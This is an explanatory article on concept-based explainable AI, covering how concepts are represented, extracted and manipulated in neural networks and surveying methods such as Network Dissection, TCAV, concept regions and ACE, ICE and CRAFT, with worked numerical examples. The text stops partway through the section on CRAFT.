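# What makes an AI method concept-based: representing, extracting and manipulating concepts to explain or control a model

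## The three operations and the two goals

Concept-based explainable AI (C-XAI) is a family of methods that describe what a neural network does through properties of its inputs that people understand, such as "striped" or "beak" for a photograph or "formal tone" for a text. It belongs to explainable AI, the wider field of making machine-learning models intelligible to the people who build, use or inspect them. Some concept-based methods also change a network's behaviour by acting on these properties. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) traces this work to a 2017 method that matched single filters of image networks with labelled visual concepts, and to two 2018 methods that matched concepts with directions in the space of a network's internal values. Researchers have since applied the approach to language models.

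### What a heat map leaves unexplained

Older explanation methods mostly show which parts of an input influenced the model's output. For an image classifier, they produce a saliency map (or heat map), a copy of the image in which the bright pixels had a large influence on the output. A common method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel is bright if a small change in its value would change the score a lot. For text, these older methods highlight the influential words.

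Such a map may be correct and still not answer the user's question. If a network labels a photograph "parrot", a bright patch over the head would look the same whether the network had responded to the hook of the beak, its colour, the eye or the outline of the head. Each map also covers only one picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that if the ears are brighter on one cat's map than on another's, nobody can tell from the two maps how much ears matter to the class "cat". Users also have no way to ask about ears specifically.

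Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could tell from heat maps what a network had relied on. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at heat maps for these networks and rated how important the picture and caption had been. The workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident in about the same share of their wrong answers as their right ones. The study was small, covered two kinds of heat map, and was run by the inventors of a competing method. But heat maps should be good at distinguishing picture from caption, because they show which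 parts of an image mattered.

In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) list technical faults in saliency maps, including that gradient-based maps may stay the same when the network's parameters are scrambled. Better methods could fix these faults. Their more basic objection is that the explanation would still be in pixels, which mean little to a non-expert. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) add in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that a saliency map relates input to output and leaves out what happens inside the model.

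Highlighted words have the same weakness. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes a practitioner with a faulty emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but several predictions are wrong. A list of the concepts that matter for each class then suggests that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks reveal data sources that number the emotions differently. This is a usage scenario, not a controlled comparison, but it shows the kind of error that a word-by-word view can miss.

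Concepts help because one word can describe many arrangements of pixels. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about textures and object parts. An explanation can also use both concepts and pixels. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) responds to criticism of pixel-based explanations with heat maps that show where each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

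### Activations, latent space and the split of a model

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. If a layer has m units, its activations for one input are a list of m numbers, or a point in an m-dimensional space. That space is the layer's latent space.

Most concept-based methods begin by cutting the model in two at one layer. Write X for the set of inputs, Z for the latent space at the cut and Y for the set of outputs. The first part, h, takes an input to its activations, the second part, g, takes the activations to the output, and the model f is one after the other:

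f(x) = g(h(x)), with h: X → Z and g: Z → Y.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) use this notation in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. Splitting the model this way leaves it unchanged and gives researchers a middle point, z = h(x), where they can read the numbers or replace them before g runs. Poché and colleagues split language models the same way and call the halves a feature extractor and a predictor.

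The position of the cut affects how well concepts can be recognised and how easy g is to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of every layer tested, but recognised objects and people better from later layers. A late cut also leaves g simple, often just a weighted sum. After an early cut, g is still a deep network, so it is harder to work out how g uses a concept.

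### Concepts and the explanations that use them

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c: X → [0,1]. A value of 0 means the concept is absent from the input and 1 means it is present; a half-hidden beak might get 0.5. The function depends only on the input, so "beak" is the same concept whichever network someone is studying. A concept representation is whatever stands for the concept inside a particular network, such as a neuron or a direction in latent space. A network's representation of "beak" can be accurate, poor or missing.

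The formula alone is too broad. The brightness of the seventeenth pixel is also a function from inputs to [0,1], but nobody would call it a concept. Kůr and colleagues describe concepts as properties that people understand, but they leave the meaning of any particular concept to a separate evaluation. A concept therefore has to pass a second test, which only people can carry out. For Schwalbe, the test is whether natural language can describe the notion.

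Poeta and colleagues sort concepts into four types and illustrate each with a bird classifier.

| Type of concept | What it is | Bird example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic concept | An attribute that people define in advance | "Beak" |
| Unsupervised concept basis | A cluster of similar samples that the network has learned | A group of green birds |
| Prototype | A training sample, or part of one, that typifies a trait | A hooked beak from a training photograph |
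| Textual concept | A piece of a written description of a class | "A bird with bright feathers" |

The four types of concept differ in where their meaning comes from and who does the work of supplying it. Symbolic concepts generally need labelled examples. Clusters need no labels, but someone has to inspect each one afterwards and decide what it shows. Prototypes are stored in the network's weights, so only a model designed around them can have any. Textual concepts come from an external language model and enter the classifier as numerical encodings of the text. In the literature that Poeta and colleagues reviewed, which runs to July 2023, they too appear only in purpose-built models. All four types can fit the function definition, since closeness to a cluster or similarity to a prototype can be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1.

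An explanation can then take three forms. A *class-concept relation* connects a concept with an output through a measure of importance or a rule such as "beak → parrot". A *node-concept association* assigns a concept to a unit inside the network, such as a neuron that responds strongly to photographs with beaks. A *concept visualization* marks the parts of the input that best show the concept. It often looks like an ordinary heat map, but it marks the concept "beak" rather than the class "parrot". Many methods combine two of these forms, because a cluster is hard to interpret without a picture of its members.

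### Represent, extract, manipulate

What concept-based methods do with concepts comes down to three operations.

To *represent* a concept is to choose the form of its link to something in the model. The simplest form is a single neuron. Researchers more often use a concept vector, a direction in latent space to which many neurons contribute, each with its own weight. They can also use a region or a subspace. Kůr and colleagues allow for this variety by reading a concept in two steps. The first maps the activations to the representation, which may be a grid of values over the image, and the second reduces the representation to one number between 0 and 1.

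Choosing how to represent a concept involves an assumption about the network. Using a direction assumes that "more beak" always lies the same way in latent space. Lee and colleagues doubt that this holds at scale, because in larger object detectors, examples of one concept spread out unevenly, overlap with those of other concepts and break up into sub-concepts. They therefore prefer regions or distributions. Directions are easy to compute, compare and add, and they remain the common choice.

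To *extract* a concept is to obtain its representation from a trained model. If the representation is a direction, extraction means finding that direction. The literature uses the word in two senses. Lee and colleagues speak of extracting representations, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models (2025)* has a step of "locating and extracting" them, which happens once per concept. The "concept extractor" of Kůr and colleagues is a function applied once per input, which takes the input's activations and returns a value between 0 and 1. Below, "extract" always means finding the representation, and the number for a single input is the *concept score*.

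To *manipulate* a concept is to change its representation or its score and then run the rest of the model on the result. In the notation above, this means replacing z with a different point z′ and applying g to it. Lee and colleagues describe concept vectors as coordinate axes, where raising or lowering one coordinate strengthens or weakens that concept in the model's encoding of the input.

Research on language models uses a similar scheme. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on steering a model through its internal representations and describes the methods as pipelines of identification, operationalization and control. Identification corresponds roughly to extracting, operationalization to representing and control to manipulating. The pipeline's only purpose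 is to change a model's behaviour, whereas concept-based methods can aim to explain a model or to control it.

### Explaining and controlling

Lee and colleagues name understanding and control as the aims behind explainable AI for images. To *explain* a model is to tell a person, in terms of concepts, why it behaves as it does, and this explanation can be true or false. To *control* a model is to change its outputs by acting on its concepts.

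Manipulating concepts can serve explanation as well as control, so the operation alone does not determine a method's goal. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models (2026)* erases concepts from a network's activations purely to explain its behavior. One of its two kinds of explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the output; the other is a smallest set that preserves the output when every other concept is erased. Wehner and colleagues, whose subject is control, note that steering a representation also tests it, because the output should change in the expected way if the representation is right. The goal depends on how the changed output is used: a researcher may compare it with the original and discard it, or it may go to the user.

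### Two practical choices

Methods differ in when they introduce concepts. A *post-hoc method* works on a model that has already been trained. A *by-design model* is trained from the start to make its predictions through concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, each unit of one layer predicts one concept. Its designers know which unit stands for "beak", so they don't need to extract concepts afterwards.

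According to Poeta and colleagues, post-hoc methods are the only option when a model already exists and cannot be retrained, and they do not affect its predictive performance. But a network that was not trained with the concept "beak" may not use it, even if an explanation based on that concept reads well. By-design models make the concepts part of the computation, though they may be less accurate.

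The other choice is whether to use labels. *Supervised* methods start from examples that people have marked as showing a concept or not. *Unsupervised* methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, which are named later. Labels are expensive because a full set for C concepts and N samples takes up to C × N judgements, so 100 concepts over 10,000 photographs could take a million. Their advantage is that people fix the meaning of each concept beforehand. Poché and colleagues treat timing and labels as independent axes, and methods exist for all four combinations. Other methods are mixtures, such as models that combine a few labelled concepts with others that they discover.

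### The concept "beak" through all three operations

If we split a bird classifier at a layer with only two units, the activations at that layer are points in a plane. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the steps are the same.

**Represent.** The chosen form is a concept vector v of length 1, a direction in the plane.

**Extract.** A researcher collects photographs with and without a visible beak, runs them through h and averages the activations of each group. The photographs with a beak average (2.6, 2.4) and those without average (2.0, 1.6). The difference between the averages points from "no beak" to "beak":

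v = (2.6, 2.4) − (2.0, 1.6) = (0.6, 0.8).

Its length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so it needs no rescaling. This is post-hoc, supervised extraction. Wehner and colleagues describe the same subtraction for honesty in a language model, using activations from instructions to be honest and from instructions to lie. Kim and colleagues instead train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as their vector.

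With the vector in hand, the researcher can score a new photograph. Suppose its activations are z = (3, 1). The concept score is the projection onto v:

v · z = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

The score of 2.6 is hard to interpret on its own. Photographs with a beak score 3.48 on average and those without score 2.48, so 2.6 is low. A threshold halfway between these averages, at 2.98, would convert the score to 0, meaning no beak.

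Now let the class score for "parrot" be g(z) = 2z₁ − z₂, which gives 5 for this photograph. Kim and colleagues define the *conceptual sensitivity* of a class as the gradient of its score multiplied by the unit concept vector:

∇g(z) · v = (2, −1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

A step of length 1 towards "beak" raises the parrot score by 0.4. This class-concept relation is an explanation, and the researcher has produced it without altering any activation. The value is 0.4 for every photograph because g is linear here. With a deeper g, it would vary between photographs.

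**Manipulate.** To remove the concept, subtract the part of z that lies along v:

z′ = z − 2.6v = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08).

The new point is the closest one to the original with a beak score of 0. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* bases its erasure method on the same idea. Applying g to the new point gives a parrot score of 2 × 1.44 + 1.08 = 3.96, down from 5. The drop of 1.04 equals the concept score times the sensitivity (2.6 × 0.4). Kůr and colleagues prove that removing a concept and multiplying by the gradient agree in this way whenever the step from concepts to output is linear apart from a constant. When that step is curved, the two can give different answers.

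If the researcher reports that "the beak direction contributed 1.04 to the parrot score" and discards z′, they have used the manipulation to explain the model. If the classifier answers "parrot" whenever the score is above 4, the erasure also changes the answer, so "beak" by itself is a contrastive explanation in the sense above.

The same subtraction becomes control if an engineer builds it into the model for every input. The parrot score is then always g(z − (v · z)v), which equals 1.76z₁ − 1.32z₂. Its sensitivity along v is 1.056 − 1.056 = 0, so the classifier no longer responds to the beak direction. The engineer could do this by editing activations as the model runs or by writing the new weights into g. Control can also mean adding the direction instead of removing it. For example, adding 2v to the original activations gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 5.8.

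Removing a concept requires choosing a baseline score. The researcher used 0, which is far below the 2.48 of the average photograph without a beak and makes the second activation negative, something many networks never produce at such a layer. If the researcher had lowered the score only to 2.48, the activations would be (2.928, 0.904), the parrot score would be 4.952 and the answer would still be "parrot". The beak's contribution would then be 0.048, instead of the 1.04 measured against a baseline of 0. Both figures are correct for their baselines, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states which baseline it uses.

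Erasing "beak" can also change the score of any concept whose direction is not at right angles to v. If "red" lay along the first unit, for example, its score would fall from 3 to 1.44. Lee and colleagues describe this kind of side effect, where changing "round" throughout a model may also change "wheel" and "car".

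## Explaining with concepts that people choose

The earliest concept-based methods aim to explain a model in terms its users already know. A doctor asking why a network graded an eye scan as diseased thinks about aneurysms and laser scars, so the explanation should use those terms. People name the concepts and supply examples, and the method checks for them in the trained model. Kim and colleagues describe this as translating between two spaces, one built from the model's inputs and activations and the other from concepts that people hold. They wanted a method that non-experts could use with any concept, and that would describe a whole class rather than one picture.

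These methods represent and extract concepts in order to explain a model. Most read the model's activations, and sometimes its gradients, without changing anything in the model. They can only test for concepts that people think to list. For example, a network may rely on a watermark in its training photographs, but these methods won't detect this if nobody has listed "watermark" as a concept. Finding concepts without labels requires other methods.

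### One neuron for one concept

In many image networks, the single neuron that stands for a concept is a filter, which detects the same pattern at every position in the image. Its activations form a grid, the activation map, with high values where the pattern appears. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each map as a candidate outline of a concept and compared it with outlines drawn by people.

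The outlines came from Broden, a collection they merged from five labelled data sets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each filter k, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the positions above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x) for each image x. If L_c(x) is the human outline of concept c, the overlap measure is

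IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where both sums run over the images. The name stands for "intersection over union". A value of 1 means that the masks and outlines coincide, and 0 means that they never touch. Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector if its value exceeds 0.04, and label it with its highest-scoring concept.

That threshold is low. Suppose a filter marks 100,000 pixels, people have marked 60,000 as "beak", and 8,000 pixels are in both sets. The union is 152,000 pixels and the overlap is 0.053, so the filter can qualify as a beak detector even though it misses 87% of the beak pixels and 92% of the pixels it marks are something else. Bau and colleagues found that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to showing that a particular filter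 represents "beak".

People mostly agreed with the automatic labels in late layers. For the last convolutional (filter-based) layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people. Both comparisons cover only filters that people could interpret.

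Bau and colleagues also compared single neurons with random directions. They applied a random rotation to that last layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation gives identical outputs. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single neurons line up with human concepts far more often than random directions do.

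### A weighted set of filters

A layer with 256 filters cannot give each of 1,197 concepts a filter of its own. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, therefore represented a concept by a list of weights, one for each filter in the layer. Their predicted outline is

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] ),

where A_k(x) is the activation map of filter k and T_k its threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 at positions above the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. A position belongs to the concept if the result exceeds ½. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights to the human outlines in Broden. They fitted a similar formula, with average activations in place of the thresholded maps, to predict whether a concept appears anywhere in an image.

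In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted filters matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them and for 88.1% when detecting them. A shortage of data explains many of the exceptions, since 103 of the 133 concepts for which the weights did worse at detection had at most 20 positive training images. These results are compatible with the rotation test because that test compared single neurons with random mixtures, whereas Fong and Vedaldi fitted their mixtures to each concept.

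Outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Filters also respond to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so labelling it "sheep" would mislead a reader.

Because the weights form a vector, researchers can compare concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbour of "dog" was "cat", at 0.81. Fong and Vedaldi also report that "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is nearest to "sky", although the similarity is only 0.17.

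Researchers still use weighted maps. *CE-FAM* (2025) represents a concept as a weighted fusion of activation maps, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses two versions of Net2Vec as baselines, the full version and one limited to 16 filters.

### A direction in latent space: TCAV

Network Dissection and Net2Vec describe what is inside a network, but they do not connect a concept with the network's output. Kim and colleagues added that connection in Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Their method also needs no outlines of the concept, only inputs that show it. It has six steps.

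1. The user collects examples of a concept, such as "striped", and a set of random inputs. In one of the original tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.
2. The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier, or linear probe, to tell their activations apart.
3. The concept vector v is the perpendicular to the probe's boundary, with length 1 and pointing towards the concept.
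4. For each input x of the class k, the method computes the conceptual sensitivity, the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v, as in the "beak" example.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.
6. The user repeats the procedure with new random sets, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ on average from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. A direction that raises the class score as often as it lowers it has an expected score of 0.5. In the original experiments, the test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer.

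Suppose a class has four inputs with sensitivities 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the sensitivities were instead 0.001, 0.001, −5 and 0.001, the score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would fall from 0.15 to about −1.25. The score depends only on signs, so it measures how widespread a positive influence is, not how strong. Kim and colleagues chose this because it is easy to read, and they note that a user could substitute a measure that accounts for size.

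The significance test does not measure the size of the concept's effect either. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045. An average of 0.52 would easily pass the test, even though the concept would raise the class score for barely more than half of the inputs.

The main early evidence for TCAV came from four networks that Kim and colleagues had trained on captioned pictures to test heat maps. They had replaced between 0% and 100% of the training captions with random words. For cabs, all four networks remained accurate on pictures without captions, which means they had relied on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept both rose as more training captions were wrong. The scores therefore matched what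 the networks had used. But the test was easy, because a picture and a printed word are very different concepts.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that is a sign of level 2 had a high TCAV score for level 1, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the network to give that sign less weight at level 1.

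### When a concept does not lie along a line

Net2Vec and TCAV both rely on the assumption that a concept lies along a direction in a network's activation space. Training tends to make classes linearly separable because the last step of a classifier is usually linear, but this reason doesn't apply to concepts, which aren't used as training labels.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates the problem with four animals. Tigers and zebras have stripes, while lions and cows do not. Suppose their activations sit at the corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but none can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. A line assigns each point z the number w · z + b, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. The numbers for tigers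 and zebras add up to 2b, and so do those for lions and cows, so both numbers in one pair cannot be positive while both in the other are negative. Subtracting one group's average from the other's also fails to give a direction, because both averages are (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent the concept by a region instead. They start with a function κ that is large when two points are close together, and define the concept density at a point z as

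ρ(z) = (average of κ(z, z⁺) over examples with the concept) − (average of κ(z, z⁻) over examples without it).

The region is where striped examples are denser than plain ones. With κ = e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two points, and one example per animal, the striped density minus the plain density at the tigers' corner is ½(1 + e⁻⁸) − ½(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.48. At the lions' corner it is −0.48, so the sign of the difference separates the two groups, which no straight line could do. In practice, the region is found by training a classifier with curved boundaries, which takes less computation than comparing each new point with every example.

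The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the share of the class's inputs that people labelled as showing the concept was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlations for TCAV were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52. The region classifiers also recognised concepts more accurately than linear probes, especially in late layers.

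The accuracy result is good evidence that regions locate concepts better. The correlations are weaker evidence that TCAR explains predictions better, because they are measured against how often a concept is present, and a concept can appear in every picture of a class without affecting the class score. TCAV at least measures a response of the output, while TCAR uses no gradient and cannot show whether the model uses what the probe has found.

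Straight boundaries also work in some cases, including one that Crabbé and van der Schaar studied. They took a network trained on the records of 171,942 men to predict death from prostate cancer, and looked for the five tumour grades that doctors use. A linear classifier recognised each grade with 90% to 100% accuracy. This was a favourable case because doctors calculate the grade from two scores that the network received as inputs.

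Lee and colleagues add to the argument against straight directions. Besides finding scattered and overlapping concepts in large object detectors, they point out that a direction doesn't specify the rate of change. A network might switch abruptly from "glasses" to "broken glasses" but move gradually from a neutral face to a smile. The path may also curve, as it does in some work on image generators. Vectors can represent that two concepts are similar, but they are poor at showing that one includes another. Regions can do this because the region for "dog" can lie inside the region for "animal".

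Lee and colleagues accept that more complex representations are harder to interpret. A direction can still be a reasonable choice if the linear probe works on examples it was not trained on. If the probe's accuracy is poor, the network may lack the concept or may represent it as something other than a direction. Training a region classifier on the same examples helps distinguish these cases. If it does much better than the linear probe, a single direction is the wrong representation.

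### Different examples, different explanations

When people define a concept through examples, the explanation depends partly on which examples they choose. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They explained the same scene classifier twice, once with labelled images from ADE20k and once with labelled images from Pascal, which are both part of the Broden data set.

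Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal data set. One neuron was labelled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. TCAV vectors for 32 concepts also differed between the data sets. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. Yet the probes worked reasonably well on both data sets. Many directions can separate the same two groups, and a probe that performs well may have found any of them.

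Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the data sets are the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They advise using examples that resemble the model's training data. This advice is sensible but often hard to follow, because few data sets have concept labels. It also limits the freedom to define any concept with pictures from a search engine, which was one of TCAV's attractions.

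Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. This is a problem because an explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and shower" suggests that the network recognises the toilet first and infers the room from it. On a measure of precision, simple classifiers reached a median of 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. All five of the top concepts for "bathroom" were harder to learn than the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This removes the most doubtful explanations but does not show that the remaining ones are right.

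A study with 125 online participants tested whether people benefit from explanations in familiar words. Explanations with more concepts were harder to use. People shown 8 concepts found 72% of those present in an image, while people shown 32 found 57%. With 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example images. Results varied widely between participants, so the advantage is small at best. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts.

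### Different layers and runs, different scores

A TCAV score also depends on the layer where it is measured, so it needs to be reported with that layer. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite earlier findings that a concept's direction is inconsistent across layers, mixes with related concepts and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Kim and colleagues reported scores for each layer from the start and regarded some of the differences as informative, such as textures influencing the output from earlier layers and more abstract concepts from later ones.

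Scores vary with the random inputs used for comparison, even when the layer and the concept examples are fixed. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so cannot tell whether the concept matters. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector is inversely proportional to the number of random inputs. Experiments on images, text, tables and combined image-text models were consistent with this.

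The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs with sensitivities close to zero. No matter how precise the vector becomes, a tiny change in it can still flip the sign of such an input's sensitivity and change the input's contribution to the score from 0 to 1. They recommend averaging several runs with a moderate number of random inputs each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For uses that need the vector itself, such as steering a model, they recommend a single run with as many inputs as possible.

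They also recommend replacing the trained probe with the difference between the two groups' average activations, the subtraction used in the "beak" example. It gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time. FastCAV, a 2025 variant that is on average about 46 times faster than training a probe, subtracts the average of all examples from the average of the concept examples. This gives the same direction. With n₁ random inputs averaging μ₁ and n₂ concept examples averaging μ₂,

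μ₂ − (n₁μ₁ + n₂μ₂)/(n₁ + n₂) = n₁/(n₁ + n₂) · (μ₂ − μ₁).

The two vectors differ only in length, which has no effect on a score that counts signs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, locate the fault in the yes-or-no vote and replace it with a gradual one. Their score for a class is the average over its inputs of

Φ(κ · S(x)/τ(x)).

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity, which measures how much it would vary if the user drew new examples. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. κ sets how sharply the vote changes from 0 to 1, and a very large κ gives ordinary TCAV. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sign.

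With τ = 0.2 for each of the four earlier sensitivities (0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3) and κ = 1, the votes are 0.98, 0.69, 0.16 and 0.93, which average 0.69. If a new run changed the 0.1 to −0.1, the ordinary score would drop from 0.75 to 0.50, and the gradual score from 0.69 to 0.59.

Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to divide the examples among several runs. They prefer to extract one vector from all the examples and then choose κ. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs and, under their assumptions, its variance is never larger. The table applies their formulas to a single input for which the concept is exactly neutral, with s = 5.

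| Method | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|
| TCAV, one run | 0.250 |
| TCAV, average of five runs | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| α-TCAV with κ = ½, matched to five runs | 0.032 |

The matched version is about a third more stable than averaging. The version that gives probabilities is less stable than averaging here, so the better choice depends on whether the user wants a steady score or one with a clear meaning. With the number of runs fixed at five, adding examples does not reduce any of the four variances. The gradual vote therefore reduces the instability for neutral concepts but does not remove it.

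Few concepts are exactly neutral in practice. Schnoor and colleagues tested ten attributes and ten classes on bird photographs, drawing new examples 250 times for each setting. For every method, the variance of the class scores fell as the number of examples grew. Scores from ordinary TCAV varied most, and those from the matched version varied least. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so users who only want to rank concepts gain little from the new score.

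The same experiment shows why better statistics cannot establish what a concept vector means. Schnoor and colleagues built two reference vectors for each attribute. They computed one from all the photographs pooled together, and the other by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and then averaging over species. The two vectors could differ considerably, because a pooled vector for an attribute such as wing colour may partly encode which species tend to have it. Adding more photographs from the same pool makes that vector more stable but doesn't remove the information about species.

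## Discovering concepts in a trained model

The number of possible concepts is unlimited, as Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, so a list that people draw up in advance can leave out what a model relies on most. In one of their examples, the most important concept for the class "basketball" in Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Someone who had tested only "ball" and "hoop" would have missed this. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

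Discovery methods, which are unsupervised, extract concepts before they are named. Because no labelled examples fix a concept's meaning, a user has to check that each pattern means something to people and that it comes from the model rather than from the method that found it.

### Clustering pieces of images: ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues developed Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which explains one class at a time. They took 50 images of a class and cut each into segments, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. They segmented each image at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They then enlarged each segment to the network's input size, ran it through the network and recorded its activations at a late layer. They grouped the segments by their activations using k-means clustering and discarded those far from their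 cluster's centre. Finally, they treated each cluster as a concept and computed its TCAV score, using its segments as the concept examples.

ACE relies on the assumption that segments which look alike to people also lie close together in latent space. In a test of this assumption, thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on what to call the concepts. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

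The concepts also affected the classifier's predictions. Removing the five most important ones made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. In another test, Ghorbani and colleagues scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still recognised more than 80% of these images, so it needed little information about how the parts fit together for those classes.

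ACE's explanations are hard to check. The method assigns each segment to exactly one cluster and discards some segments. A user cannot easily reconstruct a prediction from the clusters, and so cannot measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation leaves out.

### Splitting activations into parts: ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, addressed this problem with a method called ICE. They put the activations into a matrix A, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each filter. They then looked for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

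A ≈ UVᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or V.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds U and V that make the squared difference between A and UVᵀ small. Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U contains the concept scores for one position.

Suppose the vector for "beak" is (1, 0, 2) and the vector for "feathers" is (0, 3, 1). A position with a beak score of 2 and a feather score of 1 has the activations 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 5). NMF can assign both concepts to this position, while clustering would have to choose one. Because NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, one concept can't cancel out part of another, so the method tends to find parts that add up to a whole. This constraint also suits most image networks, whose activations at such layers are never negative.

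ICE is "invertible" because multiplying U by Vᵀ gives approximate activations that the rest of the network can process. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare the resulting predictions with the original ones. They recommend applying ICE to the last layer before the final weighted sum, where a concept's contribution to a class score is its average score over the image multiplied by a weight that is the same for every image.

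CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF. It takes rectangular crops instead of segments, because many networks are trained on crops and a crop needs no artificial filling around its edges. It also selects images by the network's predicted class, so the explanation covers the network's mistakes. For example, one network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in training pictures of people shovelling.

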